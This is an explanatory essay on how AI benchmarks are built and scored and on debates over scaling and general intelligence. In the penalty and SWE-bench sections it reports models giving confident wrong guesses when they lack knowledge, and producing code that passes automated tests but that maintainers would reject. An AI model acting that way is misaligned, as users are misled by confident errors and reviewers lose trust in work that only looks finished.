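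The tasks in cognitive benchmarks tend to be short, written and easy to mark, with one right answer. A typical example is *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE), a test of 2,500 very hard academic questions. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) banned open-ended questions and asked for short answers that are easy to verify. Only about 14% of the questions include an image.

HLE's questions are also spread unevenly across subjects. Mathematics makes up 41% of them, according to Riemer and Peter (2026) in *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, so a model that improved by 20 points in mathematics and not at all elsewhere would gain about 8 points overall. They add that people who work in communication or customer service learn "almost nothing" from the exam about which model to use. That is probably too strong, because scores on different kinds of benchmark correlate, but those correlations are a poor substitute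 for testing models on the work itself.

Some newer tests come closer to real work. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes simulated office projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of files. But the model does each task in a separate run, without access to its earlier work, so the test doesn't measure whether the model learns from one week to the next.

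A benchmark's name can make its sample of tasks seem broader than it is. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) describes a workshop where researchers discussed the "jingle fallacy", the mistake of treating two things as the same because they share a name. For example, a high score on a "reasoning" test may reflect something quite different from what people mean by reasoning. The participants could not agree on what "reasoning" means for AI.

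### Questions chosen because models fail them

HLE's organisers tested each question on several leading models before it could be submitted, and rejected it if the models answered correctly. They logged more than 70,000 attempts and sent about 13,000 questions that the models had answered incorrectly to human reviewers, who helped choose the final 2,500. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores at launch were "partially by design".

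This kind of selection can make scores rise quickly even if ability doesn't change. Suppose two models can each answer 600 of 1,000 candidate questions, and the questions one fails are unrelated to the questions the other fails. The designers test the first model and keep the 400 questions it fails. The first model then scores 0% on those questions, while the second scores about 60%. If the second model came out a year later, a chart would show this difference as a year's improvement. Real models fail many of the same questions, which makes the effect smaller.

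Luck also affects scores, because a model that gets a question right half the time may fail it during the check used to select questions and answer it correctly later. Phan and colleagues say this is why models scored above zero at all, and warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

Selection can also exaggerate real progress. It removes the easy questions and may leave many that are just beyond current models, so a modest gain in ability could make a lot of them solvable at once. This may be one reason recent benchmarks separate models more sharply than older ones.

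HLE scores have risen quickly:

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, early 2025 | GPT-4o | 2.7% |
| Launch, early 2025 | o1 | 8.0% |
| Launch, early 2025 | o3-mini | 13.4% (text questions only) |
| January 2026 | GPT-5 | 25.3% |
| January 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 38.3% |
| Autumn 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 59.1% (text questions only) |
| Autumn 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.4% (text questions only) |

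The January figures come from Riemer and Peter, and the autumn ones from Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark*. The rise from GPT-4o's 2.7% exaggerates the improvement, because the designers had removed the questions that models of its time could answer. The rise from GPT-5's 25.3% to 61.4% is better evidence, since both models came out after the selection. Riemer and Peter argue that the gains show only that models have become better at the kinds of questions in the exam. HLE scores can't settle this, because broader ability and practice on exam questions would both raise them.

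Changing the questions can also lower scores. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience, its test of factual recall, mainly by removing questions that had become too easy. Most models scored lower on the new version, though Artificial Analysis notes in *AA-Omniscience v1.1* that the models had not got worse.

### Errors in the answer key

Keeping only the questions that models fail raises the share with wrong official answers, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 300 of 10,000 submitted questions have wrong official answers, and models fail all of these and 16% of the rest. The designers would keep 1,852 questions, and the share with wrong official answers would rise from 3% to 16%. Human reviewers would then have to find the errors in very specialised material.

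Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked all 2,500 questions with help from subject experts and AI models. They judged 668 valid as published, corrected 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. One faulty question was about a technique in which one model drafts tokens and a second accepts or rejects them. It asked what share of the tokens the second model should accept if the two models are identical. The answer key gave a figure below 1 because of tiny differences in hardware arithmetic, but the correct theoretical answer is exactly 1.

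Many of the corrections changed only the written solution, which doesn't affect a model's score. The size of the score changes suggests that about a quarter of the text questions had a fault in the question or the answer. These are some of the scores before and after correction:

| Model | Original HLE | Corrected HLE |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% |
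| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% |

The corrections raised every score by 8 to 12 points but did not change the models' ranking. The original test was therefore more reliable for ranking the models than for measuring their knowledge.

Grok scored 43% on the corrected questions, compared with 29% on the whole test. This may be because some fairly easy questions got into HLE only because their answer keys were wrong. The audit may also have raised the score. Zhai and colleagues used models' answers to find suspicious questions and suggest repairs, which may have moved the answer keys towards what models tend to answer, although human experts made the final decisions. HLE's creators have since released HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions.

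### How a penalty for guessing changes the order

Most question-and-answer benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A model can't lose by guessing under this rule. AA-Omniscience instructs models to answer only if they are confident, and takes off a point for each wrong answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define the net score as

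$$100 \times \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}$$

where *c* is the number of correct answers, *i* the number of incorrect ones, *p* the number that are partly right and *a* the number of questions the model declined. If a model's answer has a probability *q* of being right, answering earns *q* − (1 − *q*) points on average, so guessing pays only if *q* is above 50%.

Results from the spring of 2026 show how the penalty can reverse an order. Artificial Analysis gave GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57% and a net score of 20, which means that it answered 37% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a net score of 33 and, according to Artificial Analysis, an accuracy of 55%, so it answered 22% wrongly. On 100 questions, that gives:

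| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Score without penalty | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 57 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55 | 22 | 23 | 55 | 33 |

GPT-5.5 leads Gemini by 2 points when wrong answers carry no penalty and trails by 13 when each one loses a point. Gemini gave 15 fewer wrong answers, so any penalty above about 0.13 points each would put it ahead. How large the penalty should be depends on the use. A wrong guess does little harm if the user will check the answer anyway, but it could be dangerous if a nurse asks about a dose.

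Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct, including partly correct answers and cases where the model declined to answer. In autumn 2026, the rate among leading models ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and one setting of Gemini 4 Carbon to 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The 59% figure comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

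A model with a low rate isn't necessarily reliable or knowledgeable. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, had a rate of 8%, which a model can achieve by declining most questions. Conversely, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy (79%) and the highest net score (67), which imply that it answered about 12% of all the questions wrongly. That is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right, so it often guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

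The net score has a weakness too. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested.

A better net score can therefore come from more knowledge or from declining to answer more often. Artificial Analysis reported in September that GPT-6 Astra scored much higher than its predecessor mainly because its hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51%, while its accuracy rose only modestly. The drop in hallucinations makes the model more useful, but the higher score is only weak evidence of greater knowledge.

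Strict marking can also make good work look poor. On GDP.pdf, a test of questions about long professional documents, a model gets credit for a task only if its answer meets every criterion, of which there are about 13 per task. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 33.2%, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). A model with a 92% chance of meeting each criterion, independent of the others, would get about that score.

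### Code that passes the tests but fails review

An automatic test can also be too lenient. The tests in SWE-bench Verified reject some correct code, but passing them doesn't guarantee that the code is good enough to use. In March 2026, METR published a study in which the software's maintainers judged the code.

Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects reviewed 296 pieces of code by five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Most of the code had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each piece (add it to the project) or ask for changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. They also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted, and would have merged only 68% of them.

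METR used this figure, 68%, to adjust for how much maintainers disagree. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's solutions, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. Even after adjusting, METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. The models' adjusted scores were on average 24 points lower than their automated test scores (standard error 2.7 points). Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points.

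Some of the rejected code was badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Some broke other parts of the software or did not fix the original problem. The later Claude models failed less often for serious reasons, so some of their improvement does not show up in the share of code that maintainers would merge.

METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what models can do. Each model had one attempt and got no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after review. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the problems. The maintainers worked without their usual automated checks and may have recognised some of the human solutions. METR found weak evidence that the share of acceptable code was growing more slowly than the benchmark score, but the difference was not statistically significant among models that were the best at their release.

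The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the figures don't describe current models. Lenient tests are still a problem, and some newer benchmarks are designed to address it. FrontierCode 2.0, for example, combines tests with a model that judges the code, and is meant to measure whether a maintainer would merge it.

### Checking a claim of general improvement

A company may claim that its new model is more generally intelligent because it beat the old one on a benchmark. The strength of that evidence depends first on which tasks were in the benchmark and how the designers chose them. A gain on tests of several different kinds of work is better evidence than a gain on one exam, especially if the company did not choose the tests. If the designers removed questions that the old model could answer, the comparison is unfair to the old model. Both models should also have had the same tools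 and memory, because these can greatly change a score.

The marking rule should match the intended use. For factual questions, the share of wrong answers matters as well as the share of right ones. For longer work, it matters whether an expert would accept the result, not just whether it passed an automatic check.

The same model can score very well or very badly depending on how repeated attempts are marked. If a model succeeds on 60% of its attempts at a task and the attempts are independent, it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only an 8% chance of succeeding all five times. The chance of at least one success is useful when someone can easily recognise a correct answer, as with a computer-checked proof. The chance of succeeding every time is closer to what matters for a model that works unsupervised.

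Whether a model beats humans depends on which humans took the test and under what conditions. On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, experts with PhDs score 65%, while skilled non-experts score 34% even with web access. A model that scored 50% would beat the non-experts but not the experts. In METR's study, the human solutions had already passed through review, so their score of 68% is useful for checking the reviewers but is not a fair target for a model's first attempt.

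Interpreting small differences between scores also requires error bars. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 2.3 points on the 2,158 text questions in HLE. By the usual formula, each score has a standard error of about 1 point, so the difference would have to be about 2.9 points to be significant at the 95% level. Comparing the two models' answers question by question could be more precise, because both took the same test. Scale Labs' leaderboard groups models by statistical significance instead of ranking them by raw score.

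The formula also leaves out differences in how developers run a test. After OpenAI changed some of the scores in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run.

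## Whether broad improvement amounts to general intelligence

People use the term "scaling hypothesis" for both a weak claim and a strong one. The weak claim is that more compute and data improve models on most tasks. The strong claim is that more compute and data, with existing methods, are enough to produce general intelligence. The rise in scores on nearly every kind of test supports the weak claim. It supports the strong claim much less, because developers kept changing their methods and training data while they added compute.

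Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, divide the hypothesis differently, into a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that prediction error falls as a power law in compute, which an experiment could refute by showing that the error has stopped falling. The strong version is that new abilities appear unexpectedly as the error falls. They argue that no experiment could refute this, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. The claim that scale is enough for general intelligence has the same defect, because unless its supporters name an amount of compute and a test, they can respond to any failure by saying that the model was too small.

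### Why prediction might require understanding

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin quote an influential argument for the strong claim from Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist. He argued that to predict text well, a model has to understand the reality that produced it. For example, a model that must continue "48 × 37 =" could memorise the answer, but it can't memorise every product. Learning to multiply takes less capacity and also works on products it has never seen. If the same is true of physics, law and human motives, a model that keeps getting better at prediction must eventually learn about all of them.

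This is a good reason to think that a perfect predictor would understand a great deal. It doesn't show how much compute a model needs to reach that understanding. Most web text is not mathematics, and a model can lower its average error for a long time by learning the style of forum posts and celebrity news. Developers speed up progress by choosing training data with more mathematics and code, but then the improvement no longer comes from scale alone.

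Sutskever now expects more progress to come from new ideas. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expected another age of research from 2026.

### The bitter lesson

The best-known historical argument for scaling is Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues that AI researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helps at first but later holds the programs back. As computation gets cheaper, simpler methods that can use more of it outperform them.

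In chess, programs that relied on massive search defeated the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes. Sutton concludes that search and learning are the two methods that seem to keep improving however much computation they get.

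These cases are good evidence about which methods win at a given task, but not about generality. The chess program that beat the champion could only play chess. The essay also doesn't claim that every method that can use more compute will lead to general intelligence, and Sutton doubts that language models will.

Sutton explained why in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. It has no goal, so nothing makes one answer better than another, and it doesn't change when something unexpected happens. Sutton agreed that language models use massive computation, in line with the bitter lesson. But they also depend on vast human knowledge, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

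Patel suggested that language models could be the starting point for such systems, because imitation gives a model a reasonable chance of getting some answers right and reinforcement learning can build on those successes. He added that a model that wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad seems to have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, because a system can compute the consequences of its assumptions, whereas it has to learn about the physical world by acting in it. He also said that starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly in practice, because researchers become locked into it.

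The evidence so far supports Patel's view in mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning began to work well once pretraining had produced models that could sometimes solve the problems. There is less evidence about tasks where a system must act and then wait for the result.

In July 2026 Sutton left Keen Technologies to start Oak Lab. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reports that the lab aims to build an agent that learns continuously on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. Sutton called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient", but Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that he still thinks language models represent about a quarter of intelligence.

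That same month, Sutton told a conference that training on human data had reached its limit and could not generate new knowledge, according to *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验* (金, 2026). Within three months, AI models were solving hundreds of open mathematical problems.

### The mathematical results of autumn 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI published 372 results on open problems from most branches of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly 9%. OpenAI later withdrew three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

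On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. The proof is about 17 million lines of code that a computer can check. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), two organisations that maintain the checking software and its library endorsed the proof the next day.

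AI had progressed very quickly in mathematics. In mid-2025, it made headlines by reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. By December 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reported that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems in a few months.

Contamination can't explain these results, because there were no published solutions to memorise. The models also didn't succeed mainly by searching for exceptions to conjectures, since only 21% of OpenAI's results were counterexamples and most of the rest proved or disproved a general statement by argument. In October, one could still suspect that AI was solving famous problems that happened to suit it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply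 that people had for decades named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a sign of very advanced AI.

It is hard to say how much of these results came from scale, better methods or people. Both companies used internal models, so outsiders can't compare them with smaller models trained in the same way. The method clearly matters, because a computer can check a formal proof, which makes mathematics unusually well suited to reinforcement learning. The amount of computation used at answer time seems to matter less than one might expect. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each of OpenAI's results cost between $100 and $1,000. If each failed attempt cost as much, the cost per result was about eleven times higher, which is still cheap for research.

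The amount of human guidance varied. According to MoveTheNeedle.news, Alpöge began with an easier version of the problem, then directed Claude towards a setting where he hoped to combine two ideas. He says Claude supplied a key step near the end, but his account doesn't establish whether either could have found the proof alone. OpenAI's results needed much less help. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that a single agent produced almost all of them, each from a single prompt. People still chose the problems, and OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, so the other prompts may have included useful hints.

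The news agency AFP reported in October 2026 that people had also used general-purpose models to solve dozens of historical ciphers within weeks. Developers probably had little reason to train models for this, so it is some evidence that the models' abilities extend beyond the skills developers deliberately train.

A correct proof or solution to a cipher is easy to recognise. A model that solves 9% of open problems is therefore very useful, because people can discard the failures, but a model that kept only 9% of a company's accounts correctly would be useless. The results are strong evidence that models can solve new and very hard problems, but much weaker evidence that they can do work where mistakes do serious harm or nobody can check the answer.

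### Whether the trend must end

Every exponential trend ends, and the trend line seldom shows when. Processor clock speeds stopped rising quickly in the 2000s, and airliners stopped getting faster in the 1970s. Scaling laws don't show when gains in ability will end, because they describe prediction error and not abilities. Developers also need ever more text, and the supply of good text is limited.

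All of this is correct, but it doesn't show that progress will end soon. Some sceptics thought in 2024 that progress might already be close to its limit, and models have improved greatly since then. The sceptics do have some support, because much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better data, not from simply training larger models on more web text. Forecasting further progress now means assuming that these newer methods will keep working too, and they have a much shorter track record.

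### Abstraction and world models

Other critics, of whom Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun are the best known, argue that language models imitate intelligent behaviour without reliable abstraction, or without a model of how the world works. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, compare language models to pigeons that psychologists trained to pick out photographs of people. The pigeons could do this with new photographs, but that doesn't mean they could reason flexibly about anything else.

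They also cite an experiment in which language models and people judged how reliable news sources were. The two often reached the same verdict, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers. Matching answers can therefore come from different ways of judging, and the difference may matter in cases the test doesn't include.

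Early in 2026, after AI had solved several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, Quattrociocchi and colleagues argued that the models had mostly recombined existing techniques, and that some of the problems had stayed open because few people had worked on them. Lack of attention can't explain the Riemann hypothesis result. Recombination might, since Alpöge describes bringing two ideas together. But human mathematicians also recombine ideas, and recombination is not much of a limitation if it can prove the Riemann hypothesis.

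The criticism that models are unreliable still applies to some of the leading models of late 2026, which often guess when they don't know a fact. The claim that models have no world model at all is harder to defend after GPT-6 Astra worked out the hidden rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games, since it had to predict what its own actions would do. Those games are simple and fully predictable, so they don't show that it understands physical or social situations equally well.

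### Learning after training

Ordinary use doesn't change a language model's parameters, so a model doesn't get better at a job over a year as a person does. Patel summarises Sutton as claiming that no amount of scaling will fix this, because continual learning needs a new architecture. He adds that every mammal can learn continually, but almost no animal can do mathematics.

Simply continuing to train a model while it is in use can cause "catastrophic forgetting", in which new training overwrites what the model already knew. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that this is "totally curable" with a method he and his colleagues have developed. If he is right, the obstacle may be smaller than critics of language models suppose, but overcoming it would require a change of method, not just more compute.

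GPT-6 Astra showed that notes can be enough for a model to learn a game. It is unclear whether notes can replace months of experience, because much of what a skilled worker learns is hard to write down.

This objection has weakened the least since 2025, but it is less clear whether it counts against general intelligence. A person who can't form new memories may still reason well about many subjects. Most people would not say that such a person had lost their general intelligence, though the person would probably be unable to hold many jobs.

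### Breadth bought task by task

The remaining objection is that models have a broad set of skills because developers trained them in each one, as in the "contingent" explanation of why benchmark scores rise together. If so, a model should be weak at skills it wasn't trained in.

The mathematical results are evidence against an extreme version of this. OpenAI's model made progress in most branches of mathematics, including on problems that only a few specialists understand, and developers can't have prepared it separately for each. But mathematics as a whole is one of the subjects they have invested in most, so the ciphers are a better test, though a small one.

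Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that if models were generally intelligent, companies should be getting more from them. They cite an economist's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and a 2025 report that only a minority of firms had seen meaningful returns. Both are weak evidence about current models, because they predate those models and companies take years to reorganise around a new technology. Epoch AI's late-2026 finding that none of six leading models met its standard for an employee is more direct evidence, though it covers only one organisation's work.

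### The argument that general intelligence has arrived

In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that current language models already have human-level general intelligence. They consider a system generally intelligent if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. They argue that it is unfair to demand that a machine know everything, avoid all mistakes or make revolutionary discoveries, because we don't require these things of people.

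The four researchers sort the evidence into three levels, according to Johnson, writing for the University of California. The lowest is ordinary conversation, and in a 2025 experiment people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time. The next is expert performance, such as winning Olympiad gold medals and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve. The researchers held that models had reached the first two levels. The Riemann proof now supports a case for the third, at least in mathematics and with a human collaborator.

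They also answer the usual objections. People have false memories, they argue, so a model can make things up and still be intelligent. Nor does a model have to set its own goals, since an oracle that answered every question correctly would be intelligent even if it never spoke first. They accept that models need far more examples than children do, but reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. This last answer contradicts Chollet, who would call the faster learner more intelligent.

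*Turing cycles* (2026) objects that human-level intelligence consists of several related abilities rather than one, so broad improvement may amount to general intelligence in one sense but not in another. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) rejects the underlying theory, functionalism, which holds that a machine that behaves like a mind has one.

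Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation of their behaviour, whereas we can explain a language model's behaviour by the fact that engineers built it to predict tokens. Vannacci would accept that a model has general intelligence only if it behaved in ways that this mechanism can't fully explain. But every computer program's behaviour follows from its mechanism, so it is hard to see how any program could pass this test. Token prediction is also a poor explanation of ability, because a model that can prove a theorem and one that can't add both predict tokens.

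The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues the point better in the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. A large enough table of stored answers could pass any typed test, yet nobody would call the table intelligent. How a system produces its answers is therefore relevant evidence. When a person answers well, we assume they will do well elsewhere because we know they used a human brain, and we can't simply assume this of a machine. No such table could have contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody had one to store. But Maudlin is right that good answers alone don't show how far a model's abilities extend.

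### Legg and Hutter's definition

Some of this dispute might disappear if researchers had an exact definition of intelligence. The most ambitious attempt is *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In each environment an agent takes actions and receives observations and rewards, and the rewards can never add up to more than 1. The agent's intelligence is

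$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent, *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, and *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. *K* is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because intelligent reasoners prefer simple explanations. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, even though a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

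The definition rightly gives specialists low scores. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores almost nothing, because chess is only one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can't act sensibly in any other. Legg and Hutter show that a trivial program that records which actions have brought rewards would score higher.

The weighting also falls very steeply as complexity rises. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits counts as much as about 10³⁰ environments of 110 bits. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that.

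Nobody can calculate the universal intelligence score exactly, because it depends on each environment's complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces that environment. To find it, one would have to check that no shorter program works, but some programs run forever, and no general method can tell which ones will eventually stop. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore tries to estimate the score.

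The result also depends on the computer language the programs are written in. Suppose in some language the single digit 0 means "chess", and every other program must begin with a 1. Chess then has a weight of one half, and Deep Blue could score up to 0.5 out of a maximum of 1. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) shows that a suitable choice of language can make any one environment determine almost the whole score. Legg and Hutter reply that switching between reasonable languages makes little difference to complexity. But even a difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

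### How the verdict depends on the definition

The same evidence about the best models of late 2026 leads to different verdicts under different definitions:

| What general intelligence requires | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Broad competence like an individual person's (the *Nature* argument) | Yes | Models perform at expert level in many fields |
| Matching a well-educated adult on ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Not on the published scores | GPT-5 scored 57%, and newer models have no official score |
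| Learning any human skill as efficiently as people do (Chollet and the ARC Prize Foundation) | Not shown | Models learn simple games efficiently, but nobody has tested the full range of skills |
| Adapting to reach goals by learning from experience (Sutton) | No | Parameters stay fixed during use |
| Reliable performance in new situations and self-directed goals (Quattrociocchi and colleagues) | No | Models still make confident errors and mostly wait for instructions |
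| High reward across all computable environments (Legg and Hutter) | None | Nobody can calculate the score, and there is no pass mark |

People who disagree about whether AI is generally intelligent may therefore agree about everything it can do. For most practical purposes, knowing which requirements a system meets is more useful than knowing whether it counts as generally intelligent. For example, the lack of continual learning matters to an employer who wants to replace a manager, but not to one who wants help with a proof.

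### The record of predictions

Several confident predictions have failed. According to Yudkowsky, a week before the Riemann proof, forecasters still expected the problem to remain unsolved until 2035. Language models have mastered the ARC puzzles and the games that followed, although sceptics had taken poor early scores on the puzzles as a sign that the models couldn't handle unfamiliar tasks. Sutton's statement that the current approach can't generate new knowledge has proved wrong in mathematics if it covers all of today's models. If he meant only training on human data, the results fit his view rather well, because models improved at mathematics by being rewarded for their own successful attempts. Supporters of scaling also made mistakes. Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most extra compute into larger models, with little more text, which misled developers for two years.

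Other predictions have held. Prediction error kept falling smoothly as researchers trained larger models on more text. General methods that use a lot of computation have continued to beat hand-built ones, as Sutton expected in 2019. Some critics said that larger pretraining runs would not be enough on their own, and developers' heavy reliance on reinforcement learning and long reasoning now supports that view. These critics were also right that models would still not learn continually in ordinary use.

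Some forecasts are testable, but it is too early to judge them. The productivity estimate covers ten years. According to 胡 (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*, Sutton said in July 2026 that general intelligence might take another 5, 10 or even 20 years. That range is so wide that it will be difficult to prove wrong before the 2040s.

The boldest claims on both sides can't be tested as stated. "Scale is enough" sets no date or amount of compute, and "this is only statistics" doesn't rule out any achievement. To be testable, a claim has to name a task, a method and a deadline before anyone knows the result. For example, a critic could predict that no model with fixed parameters will have managed a software project for a year by 2028, and a supporter of scaling could bet against it.
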